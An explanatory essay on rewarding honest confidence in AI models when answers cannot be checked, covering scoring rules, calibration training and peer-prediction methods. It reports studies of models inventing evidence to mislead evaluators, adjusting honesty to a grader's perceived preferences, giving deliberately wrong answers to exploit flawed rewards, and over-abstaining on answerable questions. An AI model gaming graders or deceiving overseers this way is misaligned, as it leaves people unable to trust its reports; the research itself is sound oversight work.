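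The trained model was better at inventing evidence, including statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. On programming problems, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, which stood in for the checks people tend to make. After this training, people accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

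However, the story experiment had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut the stories drastically. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The model that supplied the reward was given none of the story. The researchers repeated the training with full stories and a newer model, which they prompted to reason first, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the tests with people.

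This makes the study weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the model usually has the information it needs. But the study happens to match the case of the lost logs fairly closely. The model's evidence did not settle most of the questions, the grader could not check the answers, and the model learned to invent support for them. Chandna and colleagues' second run suggests that this result depends on the details. But accuracy alone can't show whether a model has become more persuasive, because that could happen while its accuracy stays at chance.

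A model may also learn to adapt its answers to whoever is grading them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a coding task.

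With an early version of the model, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. With a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points, so by then the model's belief about the grader had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise.

None of this tested unanswerable questions, and the versions were not finished products. But a model like the late version might report an honest 70% if it believes the grader rewards honesty, and name a firm cause if it believes the grader rewards a definite answer. Højmark and colleagues point out that training can't penalise this strategy where the grader rewards what the developers intended, because the model then behaves just as an honest model would. Right-or-wrong grading can have its effects without any such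 beliefs, because even a model with no idea that a grader exists would drift towards whatever earned points.

### When a guess is useful

Training should reward guessing in some cases. If both suspect changes are still running and engineers can remove only one, removing the favoured change is right in about 280 of the 400 cases, while "I don't know" doesn't help them choose. Kalai and colleagues agree that a model should guess when a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, and they propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself so that the model can take it into account.

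Even when engineers want the model's best guess, the model should present it as a guess. "The first change is about 70% likely to be the cause, and no surviving record can confirm it" supports the same decision as "The first change caused the outage", and engineers who read it know to keep an eye on the other change. If they read only that the first change caused the outage, they may close the case, and in about 120 of the 400 outages that cause would be wrong. If all 1,000 reports were written that way, they also couldn't tell which 400 were guesses.

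Measures of abstention differ in whether they count a labelled guess as an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues count any answer that expresses uncertainty or adds caveats, so a model can do well on their test and still give the engineers a useful guess. Song and colleagues count only the exact words "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues sort answers into right, wrong and abstained, and acknowledge that "I would guess" doesn't fit properly into any of the three. An overseer who rewarded only the exact words "I don't know" on the 400 outages would stop the AI from inventing causes, but would also teach it to withhold the 70% estimate that the engineers need.

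## Rewarding honest confidence where some answers can be checked

When a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, the AI can only gain by guessing. An overseer who has the correct answers can change this by either subtracting points for wrong answers or asking the AI for a probability and scoring that. The test set of 1,000 outages allows this because engineers know the cause of every outage, including the 400 whose logs they have hidden from the AI.

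### Subtracting points for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the AI's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns

p − L(1 − p)

on average. This is more than abstaining earns only if p is above

t = L/(1 + L),

which is the confidence threshold. A penalty of 1 sets it at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%.

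With L = 3, naming the favoured change in a hidden-log outage earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points on average, so abstaining is better. Over the whole test set, an AI that always answers can expect 880 − 360 = 520 points, while one that abstains on the 400 hidden-log outages gets 600. With a penalty of only 1, the AI that always answers can expect 760 points and would still outscore the one that abstains.

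The overseer can get the same result by rewarding abstention, with 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that this is the same scheme on a different scale. For example, if t is 0.75, subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns 1, 0.75 and 0 into 1, 0 and −3.

The right penalty depends on how much harm mistakes do. L = 3 suits engineers for whom removing the wrong change does three times as much harm as removing the right one does good. But the AI's answers then show only whether its confidence is above or below 75%. It says "I don't know" at both 50% and 70%, so engineers who would act on 70% confidence can't tell when the AI is that confident.

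### Scoring a stated probability

Under the Brier score, the AI names a change and states a probability q that it is right. It loses (1 − q)² if it is right and q² if it is wrong. When the true probability is p, the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Both sides multiply out to p − 2pq + q². The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on what the AI says, and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p, so the AI's expected loss is lowest when it reports its honest probability. On a hidden-log outage where p is 70%, saying 70% has an expected loss of 0.21, while saying 100% has an expected loss of 0.30.

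Not every penalty for miscalibration has this property. If the loss were simply the gap between q and the outcome, the expected loss would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when the AI claims certainty (q = 1).

The Brier score has a flaw of its own as a training reward, because it scores the confidence and ignores the quality of the answer. An AI could blame a third change that nobody made, state 0% confidence, and lose nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by giving 1 point for a right answer and then subtracting the Brier loss. The expected reward becomes

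p² − (q − p)²,

so the AI does best by choosing the likeliest answer and stating its true probability. The researchers call training with this reward RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

| Response to a hidden-log outage | Average score, right or wrong only | Average score, penalty of 3 | Average score, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured change, 100% sure | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
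| Favoured change, 70% sure | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.49 |
| Favoured change, 50% sure | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| An answer certain to be wrong, 0% sure | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0, if it counts as a wrong answer at 0% |

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which ways of combining the two parts of the reward encourage deliberately wrong answers. If the overseer doubles the weight on the Brier loss, the best expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. An AI whose best guess was 40% likely to be right would then gain by giving an answer it knew to be wrong. Replacing the Brier loss with the logarithmic loss, another proper scoring rule, creates the same incentive whenever the best guess is less than about 65% likely to be right. Tan and colleagues report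 that models trained on ordinary datasets did exploit rewards with this flaw on some questions, and that the safe rewards resisted such exploitation.

A stated probability can be treated as a set of decisions in penalty-scored quizzes, one for every threshold between 0 and 1. Saying 70% amounts to answering in every quiz with a threshold below 70% and abstaining in the rest. Adding up the scores from all these quizzes, with a weight of 2(1 − t) on the quiz with threshold t, gives exactly the RLCR reward. The overseer therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how heavily to penalize a mistake, and engineers who would act on 60% can use the same report as engineers who need 90%.

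Several scoring rules make honesty optimal but differ in how they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. If the true probability is 70%, the Brier score's expected penalty is 0.04 for saying either 90% or 50%. Tan and colleagues also tested a rule under which a right answer given with confidence q scores q and a wrong one scores q + ln(1 − q). Its expected penalty is 0.13 for saying 90% but only 0.05 for saying 50%. Models trained with lopsided rules tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. Since no training run reaches the optimum exactly, an overseer worried about confident guesses has reason to prefer a rule that penalizes overconfidence more.

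### Telling a model the penalty

If a model can already estimate how likely it is to be right, stating the scoring rule might be enough, without new training. Kalai and colleagues call a question that comes with its scoring rule an "open rubric". They added such rules to all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and tested four leading models on them. The rules offered 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, which corresponds to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer.

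They also repeated the consistency check from their earlier test, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. When the penalty was 0, abstaining made no sense, so the model picked the better of its two answers.

| Model, with the scoring rule stated | Penalty 0, one answer | Penalty 0, with check | Penalty 1, one answer | Penalty 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
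| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check improved every model's score at every penalty, although it had lowered accuracy when the questions didn't include the scoring rule. Including the rule also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 without the rule and 0.22 with it.

The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by replying "I don't know" to everything. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of a model's answers, excluding abstentions, were right. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025), the leading models tested almost never abstained on mathematics, medical and science questions, even after explicit warnings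 of severe penalties.

A stated penalty works only as well as the model's estimate of its own chances. If an AI thinks the favoured change is 80% likely to be the cause when the true chance is 70%, it will answer at L = 3, expecting to gain 0.2, and will lose 0.2 on average. Reinforcement learning can correct this because it relies on the actual scores. If answering keeps losing points, training makes answering less common, whatever the AI believed at the start.

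### Training with a penalty

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two small open models with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With retrieved documents to consult, one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, initially got 49% of a set of factual questions right and 44% wrong. After training it got 57% right and 19% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Training on correctness alone gave 60% right and 40% wrong, so the option to abstain without penalty halved the errors but slightly reduced the right answers. On a harder subset, where almost no method found the right answers, the model given this option abstained 84.5% of the time.

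Training can reduce accuracy more when the model has no documents to consult. The other model, Qwen2.5 7B, answered an average of 23% of questions correctly across four question sets before training and 19% after, while its wrong answers fell from 61% to 13%.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for abstaining. Abstentions rose from 24% to 34%, which they describe as excessive. But with 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, this change raises the confidence threshold above which a model should answer from 50% to 75%. Their main measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives no credit for abstaining, so it favours a 50% threshold. If each abstention counts for half a point, the more cautious model scores higher on their figures, by about 52 to 49, so whether a model abstains too much depends on how harmful its errors are.

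Some models clearly abstain too often after training. R-Tuning, an older method that doesn't use a reward, tests a model on each training question many times and trains it to reply "I don't know" if it never gets the answer right. Wei and colleagues trained a model on factual questions with a version of this method, using 256 attempts per question. The model then abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems and got 2% of the problems right, down from 83% before training. The model trained with penalties got 85% right.

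R-Tuning also handles noise badly. Suppose an AI names the favoured change in all 256 attempts at each of the 400 hidden-log outages. It will be right every time in about 280 outages and wrong every time in about 120. The method would teach it to name a cause in the 280 and admit ignorance in the 120, although nothing in the evidence distinguishes the two groups. With a penalty, the average over all 400 outages determines what the AI learns.

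A subtler fault is abstaining on questions the model could answer. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an untrained model sometimes replied "I don't know" to questions it mostly answered correctly on other attempts. They therefore reduce the reward for abstaining when the model's other answers to the same question are mostly right, and add a Brier penalty that penalizes errors more when the model is confident. Across two models and three datasets, training reduced the average calibration error by 31%. With a Llama model, 69% of the answers given were right, against 65% for Wei and colleagues' method. But the two methods were nearly identical on the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly, at 21.8 and 21.9 percentage points, because the more accurate model answered fewer questions.

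Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with an adjustable penalty, and the resulting balance of errors and abstentions carried over to a medical dataset the model had not seen. When the model abstained, they either passed the question to a model with a different tolerance for risk or asked the same model again. Asking again makes sense for a hard problem, where another attempt may succeed, but for an unresolvable question it brings back the guessing. If an AI abstains nine times out of ten on an outage whose logs were lost, asking it up to ten times will produce a named cause about 65% of the time.

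### Making one model follow many thresholds

A fixed penalty builds one attitude to risk into the model. The model would be more useful if engineers could state the threshold they need. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the obvious way to train this, which is to put a randomly chosen threshold in each question and the matching penalty in the reward. This failed because the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold was.

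*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If half the group abstains and half answers wrongly, a penalty of 1 gives rewards of 0 and −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the results are +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are the same. The size of the penalty affects the results only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and these were rare.

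The division may also matter for questions whose outcomes are partly random. He and colleagues cite Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec, who found that the division makes models overconfident about such outcomes.

He and colleagues removed the division. The penalty then grew without limit as the threshold approached 100%, so a few questions with high thresholds could dominate training. They therefore multiplied all three rewards by a factor that shrinks as the threshold rises, and phased this in during training. Multiplying every reward for a question by the same positive number doesn't change which response is best.

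The resulting model, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), did respond to the threshold. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

An RLCR model can serve the same purpose if software discards answers below the chosen threshold. The control is coarser, because the RLCR model that He and colleagues tested stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after training for calibration, stated confidences on coding problems cluster on a few values, which right and wrong answers share. The coarse steps hardly matter for the outages, since 70% is one of them, but they would matter to an overseer trying to separate cases at 92%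 from cases at 97%.

### Whether the honesty carries over

All of these rewards need an answer key. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for self-consistency, notes that a model cannot compute whether its answers are right, so calibration training needs an external source of ground truth. No such source exists for the outages whose logs are really lost, so the overseer has to hope that an AI that learned honesty on the test set will also be honest about those outages.

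Damani and colleagues' main experiment resembles the test set with hidden logs. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model questions from HotpotQA, which normally require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The grader still had the right answers. After ordinary training on correctness, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points. After RLCR, the gap was 3 points and accuracy was almost the same (62% instead of 63%). Most of the improvement came from the reward, since prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty narrowed the gap by only 3 points.

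A model can learn to report how strongly incomplete evidence supports an answer, at least on questions like those it trained on. But it may have remembered some of the answers from pretraining, which would be impossible for the contents of a log it never saw.

On six other sets of questions, the gap after RLCR averaged 21 percentage points, much smaller than the 46 points after ordinary training or the 40 before either kind of training. That is still a large gap, equal to the difference between saying 70% and saying 91%. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. Damani and colleagues also trained the model on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty before RLCR training on mathematics. This improved calibration on unfamiliar questions but cut accuracy on them from 51% to 44%.

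Later methods have the same weakness, despite plenty of attention to the problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites 13 papers on adding a calibration term to the reward for correctness. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. The gains partly carried over to science and general-knowledge questions, but the paper calls calibration on unfamiliar questions "challenging". Zhang and colleagues' results depended on which datasets they paired. A model they trained on TriviaQA gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA.

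A 30-billion-parameter model from He and colleagues shows that the transfer can be uneven. Its training questions came from mathematics and from HotpotQA with paragraphs removed. On new HotpotQA questions, its accuracy fell short of the stated thresholds by an average of only 1 percentage point. On SimpleQA questions about obscure facts, it fell short by 37 points, no better than a model trained on correctness alone. It abstained more than that model, and its average score, which took the threshold into account, rose from −0.31 to −0.13, still below the 0 it would have scored by abstaining on every question.

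### What trained confidence measures

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) helps explain why calibration transfers so poorly. The researchers trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers reserved whole topics for testing. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, measured with a probe that read confidence from the model's internal activations.

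Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with the models' consistency. A model is fully consistent if it puts all its probability on one option, right or wrong, and has a consistency of zero if it spreads its probability evenly. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, one model's confidence correlated 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. On unfamiliar medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models' confidence switched to following consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

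When a model is good at a task, it usually repeats an answer because the answer is right, so consistency is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy. Consistency fails as a stand-in when the model firmly holds a false belief. In the medical tests, the models were often highly confident on questions where they reliably chose the same wrong option. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors from the inside, since a firm false belief and a firm true one can produce the same internal signal.

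For an outage with no log, consistency is a poor guide to how confident an AI should be, even if the AI has no false beliefs. An AI that always names the change the evidence favours has a consistency of 1, while one that names it in 70% of its answers has a consistency of 0.12 (1 minus 0.88 bits of entropy). The evidence supports 70% confidence in both cases, but confidence based on consistency would be high for the first AI and low for the second. Training on correctness pushes an AI towards always naming the favoured change, so overconfidence is the more likely mistake.

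The problem is worse when the AI holds a false belief. Suppose database changes cause most of the outages in the test set, and the AI learns to blame them. Busy servers overwrite their logs soonest, so most of the lost-log outages come from busy servers, where database changes are rarely at fault. The AI still blames the database change in each of these outages, every time it is asked. Kalai and colleagues' check therefore finds no conflict between its two answers, and its trained confidence is high because the answers are consistent. The Brier loss would soon correct the belief if the causes of these outages were known, but they never are, so the belief persists.

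The evidence for this is still limited. Yax and colleagues used small models that answered without reasoning first, and trained them by supervised learning instead of with a reward. Damani and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning and explicit reasoning about uncertainty both help calibration generalise, and current models are far more capable than any in these experiments. But none of the experiments tested questions whose answers can never be recovered, and performance on unfamiliar questions with known answers gives little reason to assume success.

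An overseer can measure part of the risk before relying on the AI. One way is to exclude whole kinds of outage from training, such as all those on busy servers, then hide some of their logs and compare the AI's stated probabilities with the known causes. If the AI is right only 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%, its confidence about the lost-log outages deserves no more trust. The held-out cases should resemble the lost ones as closely as possible in the servers involved and in how the missing log appears to the AI. If the AI can tell a hidden log from a lost one, it may learn to be honest only where someone can check, much as late versions of o3 adjusted their behaviour to the grader's apparent preferences.

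## Scoring answers that will never be checked

When an answer can never be checked, an overseer can still compare it with other answers. The simplest way is to pay two respondents whenever their answers match, but then each does best by guessing what the other will say. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of someone labelling a picture of an Iberian lynx. If she doubts that her partner will recognise the species, she can expect to earn more by writing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", even though the second label is more precise. Lehmann reviews more than 25 payment rules designed to avoid this problem.

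### Peer prediction

Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Ivan, were watching different screens during one of the outages whose logs are lost. The first alarm on each screen points to the favoured change 90% of the time when that change is the cause, and 40% of the time when it isn't. Given the cause, the two alarms are independent. The overseer knows these figures but not what either engineer saw.

Ruth's alarm pointed to the other change. Before the alarm, the favoured change was 70% likely to be the cause. An alarm like hers has probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, so the favoured change is now 0.07/0.25 = 28% likely to be the cause. But there is still a 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.4 = 54% chance that Ivan's alarm pointed to the favoured change. If the overseer paid for matching reports, Ruth would name the favoured change even though she thinks it is probably not the cause.

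Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solve this in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) with a method they call peer prediction. Ruth reports only what her alarm showed. The overseer uses her report to calculate how likely Ivan is to report each change, then scores those probabilities against Ivan's actual report. Any proper scoring rule works, and the table uses the Brier score.

| Ruth's report | Overseer's probability that Ivan reports the favoured change | Ruth's expected loss if her alarm pointed to the favoured change | Ruth's expected loss if it pointed to the other change |
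|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured change | 82% | 0.148 | 0.327 |
| Other change | 54% | 0.226 | 0.248 |

Whatever Ruth saw, lying worsens her expected score by 0.078, the squared gap between 82% and 54%. She doesn't have to do this arithmetic herself if she trusts the overseer to do it and expects Ivan to be honest. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither engineer gains by lying while the other tells the truth.

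The proof requires that different observations lead to different predictions about the other person's report, and that everyone agree on the background probabilities. Miller and colleagues, who had product reviews in mind, acknowledge that a reviewer with private knowledge may distort her report to push the calculation towards her own view. They suggest asking her for that knowledge as well, preferably before she tries the product.

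A bigger problem is that there is another equilibrium besides honesty. If Ruth and Ivan both name the favoured change whatever they saw, each loses only (1 − 0.82)² = 0.032, while honest engineers lose 0.173 on average. An engineer who switched alone to the other change would lose 0.212. The payments therefore favour an arrangement in which the reports contain no information.

### Bayesian truth serum

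Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require the overseer to know the background probabilities. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer then earns

log (actual share giving the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares),

so it earns a positive score when it is more common than the group predicted. A second score penalises inaccurate predictions.

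Suppose the other change caused the outage, and a large group of engineers had each watched a separate screen. About 60% of them would report an alarm that pointed to that change. Those engineers would have predicted that 46% of the group would report one, and the rest would have predicted 18%. The geometric mean of all the predictions is 32%, so reporting the other change scores log(0.60/0.32) = 0.64, while reporting the favoured change scores −0.47. The scoring rewards honesty because people who have seen something expect it to be more common than others do. An honest respondent therefore expects the group to underestimate how common her answer is.

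This argument assumes a large group of honest people who start from the same background beliefs and update them correctly. Unlike peer prediction, the method gives no bonus for blind agreement. If everyone names the favoured change and predicts that everyone will, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Lehmann emphasises the method's complexity as a weakness, since an incentive has little effect on people who can't see how their answers determine their pay. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page lists applications to chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting.

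### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters usually report quantities or probabilities rather than observations. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score their forecasts on questions such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Forecasters are divided into two separate teams, and each person's prize falls with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

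Karger and colleagues illustrate the incentives with three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, and believes that anyone who does it will reach the same number, only 500 million can win. The method therefore depends on recruiting people with a reputation for careful work.

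It can still fail if forecasters expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias, arrange their answers with a friend on that team, or ignore a fact they think the other team has missed. Karger and colleagues propose large teams to address this last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

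### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters give their probabilities one after another, each seeing all the earlier ones. After every forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. The final forecast then stands in for the truth. If it is r, someone who moved the market from q₀ to q earns

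r log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Moving the market from 50% to 70% earns a forecaster 0.08 if the final forecast is also 70%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so forecasters in an uninformative market earn nothing. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead, because too little new information arrives after them to stop them from swaying the final forecast, which would determine their score.

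Honest reporting is an equilibrium if forecasters have the same background beliefs and each has an informative observation that is independent of the others' given the truth. A false report then loses influence as more observations arrive.

But if every newcomer brings a new clue of this kind, enough newcomers would settle the question. In the example of the lost logs, everyone reads the same list of files, so the last forecaster knows no more than the first. The market is therefore better suited to evidence scattered among many people than to evidence that no longer exists.

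*From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (Osipov and Osipov, 2022) outlines a play-money market that settles bets with a random draw. If the final price is 70%, the bet pays out with 70% probability. Traders have a reason to explain their views, because persuading others moves the final price in their favour. The design assumes that no single trader can distort the final price, but not that traders update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

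### Evidence from people

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people each made ten forecasts about things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes on their Brier scores. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people whose past forecasts had been unusually accurate. In the third group, a lottery decided who won the prizes.

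| Incentive | People | Median error, best estimates only | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |

Errors are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower is better. Both incentives improved accuracy. They differed negligibly when the researchers counted only people's best estimates (p = 0.40). When the researchers also counted people's estimates of how high or low each number might go, the Brier group did somewhat better (p = 0.03).

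This is encouraging, but the experiment made the problem easier than it would be in practice. As Lehmann points out, the participants predicted a separate expert panel instead of forming two teams that predicted each other. The researchers had offered that panel prizes for accuracy against real outcomes. An overseer has no such panel for a question that will never have an outcome.

A second study was closer to that situation. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would prevent. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Nobody can check those rankings directly, but the forecasters also predicted total deaths. Their median for 2020 was 280,000; the actual figure was about 379,000. So agreement between capable, independent teams doesn't guarantee accuracy.

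Other results are mixed. Lehmann describes an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy on unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did. In another experiment, people paid for matching the median forecast of film revenues did better than random guessing, but much worse than they did on other questions where the researchers scored them against the truth, though the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using these methods in practice yet.

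### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), presented at ICLR, adapts peer prediction to language models. The slides illustrate the idea with a puzzle. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The answer is 4, but most people say 3. Someone who knows this can predict that others will say 3, while someone who believes the answer is 3 has no reason to predict 4. More generally, a well-informed answer should help predict a poorly informed one more than the reverse.

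To measure this, a small "expert" model estimates the probability of one model's written answer before and after reading another model's answer. The model that wrote the second answer earns

log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer).

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores over those with low ones, without using the correct answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

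In this second round of training, four copies of one model produced the answers, and only one copy was instructed to deceive. In a separate test, the researchers varied the number of deceivers among four copies. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceivers scored higher than the honest copies whenever there were two or more deceivers. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored higher when there were two deceivers, and the results were mixed when there were three.

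The method also worked better in some subjects than in others. Across topics in mathematics, average peer scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. All the questions had known answers, and the tests don't show how the method behaves when no model can know the answer.

For the lost logs, this score could reward a shared invention more than a statement of uncertainty. Suppose two copies invent the same detailed story about a database timeout. If the expert gives that story a probability of 1 in 1,000 before reading the other copy's version and 1 in 2 afterwards, the score is log 500, or about 6.2. If both copies instead write "70% likely, and no record can confirm it", the expert may already expect that wording. If its probability rose from 50% to 90%, the score would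 be only about 0.6.

### Consistency checks

An overseer can also compare an AI's answers with one another. Exactly one of the two changes caused each outage, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. If an AI gives one change a 70% probability in one conversation and gives the other 50% in another conversation about the same outage, the overseer can tell, without knowing the cause, that at least one figure is wrong.

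Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed consistency checks in 2023 for models whose decisions people can't grade. They found a chess program that gave conflicting evaluations of equivalent positions, and a language model that predicted sports records would get worse over time. In one legal test, a model granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

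*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* measures the size of an inconsistency by the profit someone could make from it. If an AI would pay 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the favoured change wins, and 50 cents for the same bet on the other change, someone could sell it both bets and make 20 cents whichever wins. Forecasters with fewer such inconsistencies tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a model on forecasting questions also made its long-term predictions more consistent.

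Consistency can therefore be a useful sign of accuracy, but an AI can be perfectly consistent and badly wrong. In the table below, both AIs correctly put the chance that a rerun of the favoured change crashes at 90% if that change was the cause and 20% if it wasn't.

| Statement about an outage with a lost log | Honest AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|
| The favoured change caused it | 70% | 99% |
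| The other change caused it | 30% | 1% |
| A rerun of the favoured change will crash | 69% | 89% |
| The favoured change caused it, if the rerun crashes | 91% | 99.8% |
| The favoured change caused it, if the rerun doesn't crash | 23% | 93% |

Both sets of answers obey the laws of probability. But the overconfident AI's answers imply that the favoured change was the cause in 396 of the 400 outages, when it was the cause in about 280.

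A consistency check is most powerful when it ties a claim nobody can check to one that somebody can, as in the third row. If engineers can run the test for 100 of these outages, about 69 reruns will crash, well short of the 89 that the overconfident AI predicts. The AI could instead predict 69 crashes and still claim to be 99% sure of the cause, but then its answers would contradict each other. Without the reruns, the overseer can't tell which column is right.

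### When copies share an error

The main objection to scoring answers against each other is that AI models may all make the same mistake. Suppose training has left a model overconfident, and two copies of it read the same list of files and both assign a probability of 99% where the evidence supports 70%. Reciprocal scoring gives both copies the full score because their forecasts match, just as it would if both had answered 70%.

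The payment rule behind self-resolving markets is worse in this respect because, as Srinivasan and colleagues note, it pays more for confident than for uncertain agreement. The table shows the average score r log q + (1 − r) log(1 − q), where q is one copy's forecast and r is either the other copy's forecast or the true probability.

| Both copies say | Average score against each other | Average score against the true cause |
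|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| 99% | −0.06 | −1.39 |

The market pays only for changes to the previous forecast, so a second copy that repeats 99% earns nothing. But the first copy to move the market from 50% to 99% earns 0.64 if the final forecast is also 99%. It would earn about an eighth of that if it moved the market to 70% and the final forecast were also 70%.

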